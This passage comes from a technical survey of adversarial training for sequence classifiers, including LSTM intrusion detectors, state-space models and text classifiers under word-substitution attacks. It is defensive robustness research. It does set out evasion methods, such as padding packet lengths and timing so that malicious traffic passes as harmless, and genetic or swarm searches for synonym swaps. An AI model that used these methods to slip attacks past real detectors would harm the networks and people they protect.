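| Never | 50 | 1 |
| Once, before hardening | 60 | 1.2 |
| Every 10 epochs | 100 | 2 |
| On every batch | 550 | 11 |

The fixed set is cheap, but a network can learn to classify the stored sequences correctly and remain just as easy to fool. In the three-step network of the previous section, the recurrent weight was −0.5, and the sign attack turned the malicious sequence $(0.5, 0.2, 0.1)$ into $(0.4, 0.3, 0.0)$, which the network took for harmless. Suppose that training on both sequences leads to these weights:

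$$h_t=\tanh(x_t+0.5\,h_{t-1}),\qquad z=2h_3-0.4$$

The output is now +0.19 for the original and +0.05 for the stored example, so both are correct. But increasing $x_2$ now raises the output, whereas before it lowered the output. A new attack with the same budget lowers all three values to $(0.4, 0.1, 0.0)$, and the output falls to −0.12, so the network misclassifies this new version of the sequence even though it classifies all its stored examples correctly.

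In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, a study of traffic classifiers, Alatawi (2026) ran eight attacks on a feed-forward network and trained an ensemble of decision trees on a fixed set of 820,903 of the altered records. The average attack success rate was 0.41 for the undefended models and 0.03 for the ensemble. However, the 205,224 altered test records came from the same eight attacks on the same network. The ensemble has clearly learned to recognise such records, but the result gives little idea of how it would perform against an attack aimed at the ensemble.

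Rebuilding the examples every few epochs is a reasonable compromise for long sequences. The developer can continue each attack from the stored version, so a few steps per round may be enough. The developer can also keep the old examples. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* describes a loop that attacks 200 random training sequences per round and adds the results to a growing pool. The LSTM then trains for 30 epochs on those 200 originals and 200 examples drawn from the pool, so its training data continues to include examples from earlier rounds.

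### Labels and the share of adversarial examples

When altered records keep their true labels, a disguised attack is still labelled as an attack. Alatawi's ensemble instead uses three classes: normal, attack and adversarial. Another classifier predicts which method produced the altered record, which could help an investigator. But the ensemble has to learn the traces that particular attack methods leave, and a new method may leave different ones.

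In intrusion detection, attackers often want malicious traffic to look harmless but seldom the reverse, so the developer may decide to alter only the malicious sequences. Adding the altered copies to the training data changes the class balance. Hartl and colleagues used two traffic datasets, CIC-IDS-2017 and UNSW-NB15, in which attacks make up about 25% and 3.5% of the connections. Adding one adversarial copy of each attack raises these shares to 40% and about 7%.

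A network trained on more attacks tends to raise more alarms. This moves the decision boundary away from every malicious sequence, so the attacker has to make larger changes even if the network has learned nothing about adversarial examples. To measure how much of the gain comes from this shift, the developer can train a control model on plain duplicates of the malicious sequences and compare the two models at the same false alarm rate. Giving each original and its adversarial copy half the usual weight in the loss would avoid most of the shift.

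### Attack steps, budget and computing cost

The effect of the number of steps depends on their size. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual step size as $\varepsilon/K$, the budget divided by the number of steps. With this step size, an attack reaches the limit for a feature only if every step goes in the same direction, and if it starts at a random point near one limit, it cannot reach the other. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 0.007 with a budget of 0.031 on colour images. These steps add up to more than twice the budget, so the attack can change direction and still reach the limit.

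Adversarial training may have produced only a modest gain in one time series study because the attack steps were too small. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, trained a convolutional network on adversarial examples from 40 steps of projected gradient descent. Over 128 datasets, average accuracy under the same kind of attack rose from 43.7% to 53.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.7%. The attacker could change each value by up to 0.1, but the stated step size was 0.0005. If the training attack also used this step size, its 40 steps could change each value by at most 0.02, a fifth of the change allowed when the network was tested.

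Han also measured how much a fresh attack on every batch slows training. Based on the number of passes, a 40-step attack should make training take about 41 times as long. In practice, it took 22 times as long as ordinary training for this network and 38 times as long for a second one. Averaging six networks, five of them trained with different random distortions of the input, took less than a third as long as adversarial training and did better under five of the six attacks. Since these distortions are random, an attacker who averages the gradient over many draws might do considerably more damage.

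The developer can raise the budget gradually, for instance in equal steps over the first third of training, so that the network has time to learn the classes before it is trained on the full attack. Otherwise it may assign every input to one class, which is easy to mistake for robustness because no attack can lower the accuracy any further. Qi and colleagues got this result on handwritten digits with YOPO, a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. For all five of their networks, accuracy was 11.35% both on unaltered images and under every attack. They attribute this to the way YOPO relies on the first layer, so a smaller initial budget might not have helped.

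### When to stop

Long adversarial training can cause robust overfitting, in which robustness to new inputs falls while robustness on the training data still improves. In one of the image experiments by Qi and colleagues, robust accuracy on test data peaked at 40.5% in epoch 39 and fell to 30.7% by the end of training at epoch 180. Accuracy on the adversarial training examples rose throughout.

The developer should therefore keep the weights with the highest robust accuracy on validation data, as in step 5 of the loop. Qi and colleagues chose their best weights by robust accuracy on the test set, so the accuracies they report for those weights are slightly too high. They also report accuracies for the final weights, which for most of their networks differ from the best by only about a percentage point.

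### Learning to resist only the single-step attack

Training with the fast gradient sign method needs only one attack step per batch, which roughly doubles the computation, but it can fail abruptly. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes networks whose robustness increases during the first epochs and then vanishes within a few iterations. *Fast is better than free* (2020), which named this failure catastrophic overfitting, reports that accuracy under projected gradient descent suddenly dropped to 0%, even on the training data.

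A network can pass the single-step test because that attack checks only one point. Suppose that a malicious sequence has the following score when the attacker moves it a distance $d$ along the gradient, and that a positive score means "malicious":

$$z(d)=0.3-12d+110d^2$$

With a budget of 0.1, the single step goes straight to $d=0.1$, where the score is +0.2 and the answer is correct. Halfway there, the score is −0.025 and the answer is wrong. A two-step attack would find this error. Training on the end point alone does not penalize it, so a network with a curved score like this one can have a training loss just as low as a robust network's.

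Catastrophic overfitting is hard to notice without testing against a stronger attack. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), an image network's accuracy under the single-step attack jumped at around epoch 13 on both training and test data, while its accuracy under a ten-step attack collapsed. Training with a single step of DeepFool failed in the same way, so the sign method is not the only cause. The collapse also comes at an unpredictable epoch. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain single-step training collapsed at around epoch 30, while a "fast" variant lasted until around epoch 180.

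Several remedies need little extra computation. *Fast is better than free* recommends checking accuracy on a small batch with projected gradient descent and stopping when it drops, which rescues some of the failed runs. The failed runs in that paper often used attacks that started from the unaltered input or took too large a step. Adding noise to the training attack also helps and needs no extra computation, according to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), but even the noisy version fails at larger perturbation budgets. Another warning sign is a growing gap between the network's scores on single-step and many-step examples, which *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* measures directly.

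All of this evidence comes from images. LSTM gates can saturate, which is another way for gradients to become misleading, so it would be unwise to assume that LSTMs are immune to the problem. The stopping rule in the vehicle study with the growing pool is therefore risky, because it relies on accuracy under the single-step attack, which rises at the moment of collapse.

### An LSTM that detects network attacks

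The study by Hartl and colleagues remains the most detailed account of adversarial training for a recurrent classifier of network traffic. Their LSTM has three layers of 512 units. For each packet, it receives the ports, protocol, length, direction, time since the previous packet, and TCP flags. Each dataset contains more than two million flows, where a flow is all the packets of one connection. The researchers trained on two thirds of the flows and tested on the rest.

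The attacker can alter two features, packet lengths and the gaps between packets, but can only increase them, because a shorter packet would carry less information and a shorter gap might be physically impossible. The attacker can usually alter only the packets sent to the victim. Botnets are an exception, because the attacker controls both ends of the connection.

The researchers compared three attacks. Their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack uses the L1 distance and aims for the network to be 55% confident that the flow is harmless, which is slightly past the decision boundary. This margin helps keep the flow misclassified despite random delays on the way to the victim. For projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method, they limited the L-infinity distance to the average that the Carlini-Wagner attack had needed.

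The Carlini-Wagner attack was the most successful, disguising about 80% of the attack samples at acceptable distances, and the single-step method was the least. Success varied by category, and the LSTM still detected at least 66% of flows in the largest group of port scans. Surprisingly, projected gradient descent hardly improved when the researchers raised its limit. They conclude that an attack should follow the score instead of the loss. That is plausible, but an attack that doesn't improve with a higher limit may also be stuck, so the result may reflect their settings more than the method.

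The training data for adversarial training included one altered copy of every attack flow, labelled as an attack. Ten iterations of the Carlini-Wagner attack alternated with 10 epochs of training, which divided the computation equally between the two. The Adversarial Robustness Score, which is the distance needed to disguise the easier half of the flows in a category, rose gradually during training. After a few epochs, the attack could no longer produce a significant number of adversarial flows for most categories in either dataset.

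After 50 epochs, accuracy on unaltered traffic was almost unchanged. The hardened model caught slightly more attacks but raised somewhat more false alarms, which the researchers attribute to the larger share of attacks in training. Extra false alarms don't affect accuracy much on UNSW-NB15, where over 96% of flows are harmless. The baseline there raised about 70 false alarms per 10,000 flows, and doubling that number would have lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

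The researchers ran the attack again on the hardened model, which is much better evidence than replaying old examples. But they report the gain only for the attack they used in training. Its L1 distance favours large changes to a few packets, and a network hardened against these could still be vulnerable to small changes spread over the whole flow. The search may also have become stuck on the hardened model, making it look more robust than it is. Running their other two attacks on it would have helped check for these problems, although both were weak even against the baseline.

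### Removing the features that an attacker can alter

Hartl and colleagues also tried the simpler defence of training the LSTM without packet lengths and timing. If an attacker can alter only these features, this rules out adversarial examples, so there is no need to test for them with an attack. When they removed the two features only for packets sent towards the victim, botnets could still disguise their traffic by altering packets in the other direction.

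On CIC-IDS-2017, accuracy per flow fell only from 99.7% to 99.3%. Accuracy per packet fell from 99.1% to 98% with the features removed in one direction and to 96.7% with them removed in both, so the share of misclassified packets more than tripled. The loss is mainly in the first packets of a flow. The detector still recognises most attacks, but it raises the alarm later, which matters if the operator wants to interrupt an attack in progress.

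Another of their experiments explains why the loss per flow is so small. They trained an LSTM to cope with missing features and then withheld them one at a time. Accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points without the destination port, by 0.1 points without packet length, and not measurably without timing. Packet length and timing, the two features that let the attacker disguise 80% of the samples, therefore added almost no information beyond what the other features provided.

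Removing these features gives complete protection only against the assumed attacker. The LSTM treated high destination ports as a sign of an attack, and someone who controls both ends of a connection could choose a low one. An attacker might also add packets. Still, where classifying the whole flow is enough, removing these features is better supported than adversarial training, because the result does not depend on how well anyone searched for adversarial examples.

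### Recent results for vehicles, traffic and speech

The vehicle study with the growing pool is the most informative recent test of a hardened LSTM. The network reads ten seconds of 20 signals from a car and has to recognise false data injected during one of those seconds. The researchers trained it on single-step examples or on examples from a 20-step version of the same method. In some runs they kept only the examples to which the network gave less than 50% confidence in the true class, so that it trained only on those that fooled it. The table shows its accuracy in percent:

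| Training examples | Unaltered | Single step | 20 steps | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 37 | 32 | 1 |
| Single-step, all | 97.9 | 99.5 | 96.3 | 63.7 |
| Single-step, successful only | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| 20-step, all | 99.5 | 97.9 | 99.5 | 25.3 |
| 20-step, successful only | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 93.2 |

The network trained on single-step examples also resisted the 20-step attack, so the second row does not show catastrophic overfitting. But resisting these two attacks did not ensure resistance to DeepFool. The network trained on 20-step examples lost three quarters of its accuracy under DeepFool and did worse than the one trained on single-step examples. DeepFool has no fixed budget, though, so it may have succeeded with larger changes than those used in training. The study reports DeepFool's average distances only for the undefended network.

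Keeping only the successful examples appears to help greatly, but an attack without a budget should eventually fool almost any classifier, so its failure on 99% of inputs is suspicious. The attack may have failed because the researchers also perturbed the test inputs as part of the defence. DeepFool stops just beyond the decision boundary, so another small change can push the sequence back to the correct side. An attacker who knew about this step could move the sequence a little further past the boundary.

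The test set is also small, with 189 sequences, so 99.5% accuracy means a single error. Neighbouring sequences share nine of their ten seconds, so many test sequences are near copies of training sequences unless the researchers kept neighbours together when they split the data. The large gain over the undefended network is probably real for the attacks used in training, but the differences of one or two points mean little.

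There is less evidence on GRUs. Alatawi cites an earlier study by Fu and colleagues in which adversarial training made LSTM, GRU and convolutional traffic classifiers more robust to the fast gradient sign method. This is weak support, because results against that attack can be very misleading after single-step training. Raj and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's gates may filter out small perturbations, but they gave their LSTM each connection as a single time step, so the idea still needs to be tested on sequences with multiple steps.

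For speech, *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) compares an ordinary classifier with one trained on adversarial examples generated by projected gradient descent. As the perturbations grow, the ordinary model's accuracy falls rapidly and the hardened model's only modestly. The test again uses the same attack as the training. The paper justifies this by the convention that a model that withstands projected gradient descent also withstands all other gradient-based attacks, which the paper regards as weaker. Experiments on state-space models contradict that convention.

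### State-space models

State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks. Their basic layer updates its state without a tanh or gates:

$$h_t=\bar A h_{t-1}+\bar B x_t,\qquad y_t=\bar C h_t$$

In older versions, such as S4, DSS and S5, the three matrices are the same at every step. Because the layer is linear, a computer can process all steps of a long sequence in parallel. Mamba, the best-known recent version, computes part of the matrices from the current input. Mega combines a simple state-space layer with attention, which transformers use to compare all positions of a sequence.

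Qi and colleagues trained all five on images presented as sequences of pixels: 784 steps for a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and 1,024 for a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. They tested them with ten steps of projected gradient descent and with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four stronger attacks. With ordinary training, all five had less than 1% accuracy under AutoAttack. After training on ten-step examples, the accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

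| Model | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after | Ten steps, after | AutoAttack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8 | 64.7 | 36.2 | 30.9 |
| DSS | 76.0 | 64.9 | 37.3 | 31.7 |
| S5 | 70.3 | 53.9 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| Mega | 79.1 | 72.5 | 40.5 | 25.8 |
| Mamba | 72.6 | 58.7 | 36.0 | 33.1 |

Adversarial training raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 25 to 33 percentage points and lowers clean accuracy by 7 to 16 points. Qi and colleagues conclude that attention gives the best balance and that Mamba's input-dependent matrices bring no benefit. However, the ranking depends on the attack. Mega, which uses attention, leads under ten steps of the training attack but comes last under AutoAttack, where Mamba comes first.

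Mega does lead under AutoAttack, with 37.5%, after training with a method called TRADES. This method keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered input and adds a penalty if the output changes under attack:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{x'\in A(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Here $p$ denotes the network's class probabilities, KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

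On the handwritten digits, whether adversarial training worked depended on the method. After training on examples from a ten-step attack, S4 classified 99.9% of images correctly under that attack but only 0.3% under AutoAttack. With TRADES, it reached 99.1% and 89.0%. The first model also classified only 53.3% of unaltered images correctly. An attacker can always leave an input unaltered, so accuracy under a competent attack cannot be higher than clean accuracy. If it is higher, a developer knows that the attack has failed without having to run a stronger one. The second row of the vehicle study's table shows a mild case, with 97.9% accuracy on unaltered sequences and 99.5% under the single-step attack.

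Qi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why pure state-space models gain little from adversarial training. For fixed matrices, they bound the expected change in the output:

$$\mu^2 c_1\sum_{j=1}^{L}|\lambda_{\min}|^{\,j-1}(\bar C\bar B)^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\|y'-y\|^2\;\le\; c_2 M\sum_{j=1}^{L}|\lambda_{\max}|^{\,j-1}(\bar C\bar B)^2$$

Here $L$ is the length of the sequence, $\mu$ the mean change to an input, $M$ a limit on the mean square of that change, $c_1$ and $c_2$ constants, and $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ the eigenvalues of $\bar A$ with the smallest and largest absolute values. According to the paper, the lower bound implies an error that training cannot remove and that grows with $L$.

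The argument is weaker than it looks because the lower bound is zero if the attacker's changes average out to zero. Training can also reduce the bound by changing the matrices, though this may lower clean accuracy. In a stable model, the bound does not grow without limit as the sequence gets longer. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, for example, the sum never exceeds 10.

For Mamba, they argue that the error can explode because $\bar B$ becomes infinite as the model's internal time step $\Delta$ approaches zero. With a single state, the formula is

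$$\bar B=\frac{e^{\Delta A}-1}{\Delta A}\,\Delta B$$

The numerator shrinks along with the denominator, so the fraction approaches 1 and $\bar B$ approaches zero. With $A=-1$, $B=1$ and $\Delta=0.01$, $\bar B$ is about 0.01. The measurements are more convincing than the derivation. After TRADES training, the difference between attacked and unaltered sequences grew more than 40-fold across Mamba's state-space component, far more than in the other models. This growth is still unexplained.

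After training on ten-step examples, attention reduced such differences by over 90% on training data but only by about 60% on test data, which fits Mega's robust overfitting. Qi and colleagues therefore added a small layer that rescales the output of the state-space component. With TRADES, the best version of this layer raised DSS's accuracy from 65.1% to 69.4% on unaltered photographs and from 32.6% to 37.6% under AutoAttack. With ordinary adversarial training, the same layer raised accuracy under the ten-step attack used in training from 37.3% to 40.7% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 28.5%, so testing with the training attack alone would have missed the loss of robustness.

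In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used adversarial training on a state-space model that predicts numerical series such as the hourly electricity use of a single customer. The attacker has no distance budget but must avoid triggering a detector. This can allow very large changes, because in some models an attack can drive the hidden state far from its normal range while barely registering on the detector. Adversarial training reduced the average error under attack by up to 10%. Attacks that used no gradients caused at least 33% more error than projected gradient descent with a small step size, so a model trained and tested only with such small steps could look considerably safer than it is.

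## Running adversarial training on words and other discrete tokens

The training loop for numerical sequences cannot be applied directly to words, because a gradient step on a word's vector almost always ends at a point that matches no word. A dictionary of 10,000 words occupies only 10,000 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

A gradient attack on word vectors can miss a substitution that would cause an error, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose that the original word lies at (0, 0), its two acceptable substitutes lie at (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the score for the correct class is $z=0.5-a+b$ for a word at $(a,b)$. A negative score means an error. Following the gradient, the attacker raises $a$ and lowers $b$. A step of length 1 leads to (0.71, −0.71), where the score is −0.91, but no word has this vector. The nearest word is still the original, so rounding to the nearest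 word undoes the attack. The substitute at (2, 1) would have caused an error, since its score is −0.5.

Bělohlávek, Plátek and colleagues (2018), in *Using Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing*, expect the word nearest to a perturbed vector to be the original one. If it is a different word, the network still may not respond to it as it did to the vector.

The developer can train on the perturbed vectors anyway, search for real substitutions that fool the network, or train on the region that the substitutes' vectors span. The costs differ greatly:

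| Training examples | Work for each text | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed vectors | One gradient step | About twice ordinary training |
| Real substitutions | A search that tries out many altered texts | Up to thousands of forward passes |
| Points in the region spanned by substitutes | $K$ gradient steps | About $K+1$ times ordinary training |

### Perturbing the word vectors of an LSTM

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, took the first approach with an LSTM of 1,024 units that they had already trained as a language model. Let $s$ be the vectors of all the words in a text, joined end to end. The perturbation is

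$$r=-\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\log p(y\mid s;\hat\theta)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the true class $y$, and $\hat\theta$ is a fixed copy of the current weights. The fixed copy means that training does not differentiate through the construction of $r$. Each update takes three steps:

1. Run the network forward and backward on the original text, which gives $g$ as well as the usual gradient for the weights.
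2. Add $r$ to the word vectors.
3. Run the network forward and backward on $s+r$ with the true label, and update the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.

The network could make the perturbation insignificant by learning word vectors with very large norms. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues rescale the vectors so that each component has mean 0 and variance 1 over the words of the training texts.

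They also tested a "virtual" version whose extra loss, like the penalty in TRADES, depends only on how much the output changes. It needs no labels, so it can also train on unlabelled texts. The table gives the error rates in percent on unaltered test data:

| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Elec product reviews | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
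| RCV1 news articles | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |
| DBpedia encyclopedia pages | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | not reported |

On the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, the adversarial version made about 295 fewer errors than the baseline. Random perturbations lowered the error rate only to 7.20%, so most of the improvement came from the direction of the perturbation. In the table, only the virtual version on Rotten Tomatoes did not improve on the baseline. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the unlabelled texts outweighed the few short labelled ones, so training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

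All of these figures are clean error rates. Miyato and colleagues propose the method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", that is, to reduce overfitting. They say they no longer intend it as a defence, because the perturbed vectors match no words and an attacker presumably cannot reach the vectors directly.

By a rough calculation, these perturbations are too small to turn one word into another. An IMDB review averages 239 words, each represented by a vector of 256 numbers. With $\varepsilon=5$, a value that worked well on these reviews, a perturbation spread evenly over the review moves each word by about 0.3. A rescaled word vector has a length of around 16, and the nearest neighbour of "great" is about 9 away, judging from the distances that Miyato and colleagues give. The perturbation would not reach that neighbour even if all of it fell on "great".

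Adversarial training rearranged the word vectors in a useful way. In the baseline network, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", since both words fit the same places in a sentence. After the training, it was the nineteenth.

The gains on clean data are less consistent without a pre-trained language model. Bělohlávek and colleagues trained bidirectional GRUs, starting from random word vectors, and perturbed the vectors with the sign method. They used eight datasets, one of them in four sizes, which gives eleven comparisons with an unregularised network. The main score (accuracy or F1) rose in five, fell in five and stayed the same in one.

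The largest gain in accuracy, from 47.9% to 67.2%, was on a set of artificial reasoning questions where the baseline had learned nothing. The baseline's average loss was 0.694, almost the same as the 0.693 from guessing between two answers at even odds. The largest fall, from 73.4% to 66.7%, was on a task of telling similar languages apart with 130,000 training texts. Bělohlávek and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps large networks that overfit and matters less as the training set grows. The language task supports the second point only weakly, because adversarial training raised accuracy with 10,000 texts, lowered it with 70,000 and 130,000, and raised it slightly with 190,000. The researchers did not attack any of the networks, so they too left robustness unmeasured.

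### Searching over real substitutions

To train on texts that an attacker could actually write, the developer first needs a list of allowed replacements. *SAFER* (2020) defines the attacker as someone who may replace at most $R$ of the $L$ words in a text, each with a synonym from a fixed table. If every word has $m$ substitutes, the number of possible texts is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{R}\binom{L}{k}m^k$$

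which is far too many to try one by one for all but the shortest texts. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, search this set with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most promising ones. The attack needs only the network's output probabilities. Its basic operation replaces a single word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close synonyms and leaving out common articles and prepositions.
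2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together, and drop any that are too far away. These vectors are independent of the target network.
3. Keep the four that fit the surrounding words best according to a language model.
4. Insert the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class.

The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Apply this operation to the original text 60 times, which gives a population of 60 altered texts.
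2. Classify them all, and stop if the best one has fooled the network.
3. Otherwise, keep the best text and create 59 new ones. For each, draw two parents, favouring those with a high probability of the wrong class, take each word at random from one parent or the other, and replace one more word.
4. Return to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified 90% of IMDB reviews correctly. They took 1,000 reviews that it had classified correctly, limited the texts to 100 words, and allowed changes to at most 20% of the words. Their population-based search fooled the LSTM on 97% of these reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeating the search's basic operation without a population fooled it on only 52% and changed more words. When 20 volunteers judged the sentiment of 100 altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original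 label.

With these settings, one search can take about 6,000 forward passes. A successful attack took an average of 43.5 seconds on one graphics processor, so generating 1,000 adversarial examples takes about 12 hours. Attacking all 25,000 training reviews once would take nearly 13 days, which rules out rebuilding the adversarial examples in every epoch.

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, made the search more effective in two ways. They chose substitutes with the same "sememes" as the original word, the smallest units of meaning that linguists assign to words, which gives about 14 substitutes per word on IMDB compared with 3.4 for Alzantot and colleagues' method. They also replaced the genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimisation, in which each of 60 altered texts moves towards the best version it has reached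 and the best that any of them has reached. Against a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB, the attack succeeded on all of the sampled reviews and changed 3.7% of the words, while Alzantot and colleagues' attack succeeded on 86.9% and changed 9.8%.

An attacker can also search over changes to a program's calls. One call can seldom replace another, so an attacker who wants the program to keep working would normally insert calls that have no effect instead. With 20 such calls to choose from, there are about 10,000 ways to insert one into a sequence of 500 calls and about 50 million ways to insert two.

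### Why adding adversarial examples gave no robustness

Alzantot and colleagues also tried to defend their LSTM by adding 1,000 adversarial examples, built from training reviews, to the training set and training a new network from scratch. The new network classified almost all of these examples correctly, but the team found no additional robustness on test data. They give no attack success rate for the new network, so a small effect in either direction is possible.

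They attribute the failure to the variety of changes the attack can make. If 100 words in a review each have eight substitutes, each word can take nine forms, and the review has $9^{100}$, or about $3\times10^{95}$, versions. Limiting the attack to 20 changed words still leaves about $6\times10^{38}$ versions. A set of 1,000 examples includes only one version of each of 1,000 reviews.

A network that treats every word like its synonyms would resist all the combinations without having seen them, so these numbers do not prove that the defence had to fail. But 1,000 examples are too few to teach even the individual synonyms. With about 15 changes each, they contain at most about 15,000 different replacements, while a dictionary of 10,000 words with eight substitutes each has 80,000. The examples were also a fixed set, built for the old network.

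Qin, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sequence Modeling Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks via Sememes*, repeated the experiment with 57 times as many examples. Their networks read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added 57,000 adversarial examples, about a tenth of the training set, and ran Alzantot and colleagues' attack. The table shows the attack success rate in percent:

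| Network | Ordinary training | With adversarial examples | Best version with sememes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 65.5 | 66.4 | 62.9 |
| GRU | 66.3 | 67.6 | 65.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 64.8 | 65.9 | 62.4 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 65.5 | 66.6 | 63.3 |

The attack's success rate rose by 0.9 to 1.3 points on all four retrained networks. Qin and colleagues give no significance test for these increases, and on a test set of 10,000 pairs, chance could explain an increase of this size in any one network. Still, because the rate rose on all four, the training is unlikely to have had a useful benefit. Their own method, which feeds the network the sememes of each word, lowered the success rate by only 1.3 to 2.7 points.

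The number of combinations cannot explain this result. The attack alters only the second sentence, which averages eight words, and can change at most a quarter of them. With eight substitutes per word, a sentence of average length has fewer than 2,000 possible versions.

Wrong labels may be part of the explanation. If replacing a word changes a sentence's meaning, the example keeps a label that no longer fits, and the network learns an error. Zang and colleagues asked people to judge altered sentences from film reviews. The sentences averaged 17 words. For Alzantot and colleagues' attack on a bidirectional LSTM, the judgments matched the original label for 65.5% of the altered sentences, compared with 90% of the unaltered ones. One wrong word matters more in a short sentence than in a long review, which could explain why the volunteers in the earlier study agreed with the labels much more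 often.

Zang and colleagues obtained a small gain from the same kind of retraining. They added 692 adversarial examples, a tenth of the training set, and attacked the retrained network with three methods. Training on examples from their own attack lowered the success rates by 2.9 to 3.5 percentage points. Using only examples whose labels they had checked by hand lowered them by 3.5 to 5.1 points. They tested on a sample of 1,000 sentences, so chance could account for a point or two of these reductions. Their strongest attack succeeded on 93.8% of the sentences before retraining and on about 89.5% after training on the checked examples.

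### Training on the region between substitutes

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, avoid the slow search by allowing each word's vector to move anywhere between the vectors of its substitutes. This region is their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. In the two-dimensional example, it is the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Other methods use the smallest box around the points, which is convenient for computing interval bounds, or a ball around the original word. The score $z=0.5-a+b$ shows what the extra space does:

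| Region | Area | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1.5 | −0.5, at the substitute (2, 1) |
| Smallest box | 4 | −1.5, at (2, 0) |
| Disc that reaches both substitutes | 15.7 | −2.7 |

The lowest score is at a real word only in the triangle. A network could classify all three words correctly and still fail at (2, 0), and training on the box would then penalise an error that no text can cause. Dong and colleagues note that the unnecessary space can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

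To stay inside the hull, they write every point in it as a weighted average of the substitutes' vectors:

$$\hat v(x_i)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v(s_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{u_{ik}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the $j$-th substitute of word $i$, with the original word included, and the attack adjusts the numbers $u_{ij}$. The weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1 for any values of $u_{ij}$, so no projection is necessary. Training then repeats these steps:

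1. Look up the substitutes for every word in the batch, and set starting values for $u_{ij}$.
2. Take $K$ gradient steps on $u_{ij}$ to make the network's output differ as much as possible from its output for the original text.
3. Update the network's weights and the word vectors, using the loss on the original text plus a penalty for that difference.

An average of several words is not itself a word, so in step 2 Dong and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the entropy $-\sum_j w_{ij}\log w_{ij}$, which is zero when one substitute has all the weight. In one comparison, leaving out this penalty lowered robust accuracy from 75.7% to 61.6% under one attack and from 78.2% to 75.1% under another.

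They tested their method against earlier ones with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search and with PWWS, a greedy search that replaces influential words first. The table shows the accuracy in percent of a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB:

| Training | Genetic search | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Miyato and colleagues' perturbed vectors | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Boxes | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| Substitutions chosen by gradient | 72.5 | 66.7 |
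| Convex hull | 79.0 | 77.1 |

These results are much better evidence than a test with the training attack, because the hull method trains on averages of word vectors while both test attacks search over real words. The second row also supports Miyato and colleagues' statement that their method is not a defence, since an LSTM trained with it still misclassifies at least 80% of the reviews under attack.

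Boxes worked less well for the LSTM than for a convolutional network, which reached 75.0% and 69.5%. Dong and colleagues argue that the unnecessary space also grows with a network's depth. An LSTM processing 100 words applies its layer 100 times in a row, so this growth may affect it more.

The fourth row is a cheaper alternative. It estimates the effect of replacing a word $w$ with $w'$ from a single gradient:

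$$L(w')-L(w)\approx\big(v(w')-v(w)\big)^\top\nabla_{v(w)}L$$

One backward pass can rank all the substitutes for every word in a text. The estimate may be poor when the vectors of a word and its substitute are far apart, but the method still brought the LSTM to within about seven points of the hull method under the genetic search. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) also uses gradients to choose synonyms quickly enough for training. However, Bouri and Saoud note in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) that training with such fast attacks still takes significantly longer than ordinary training.

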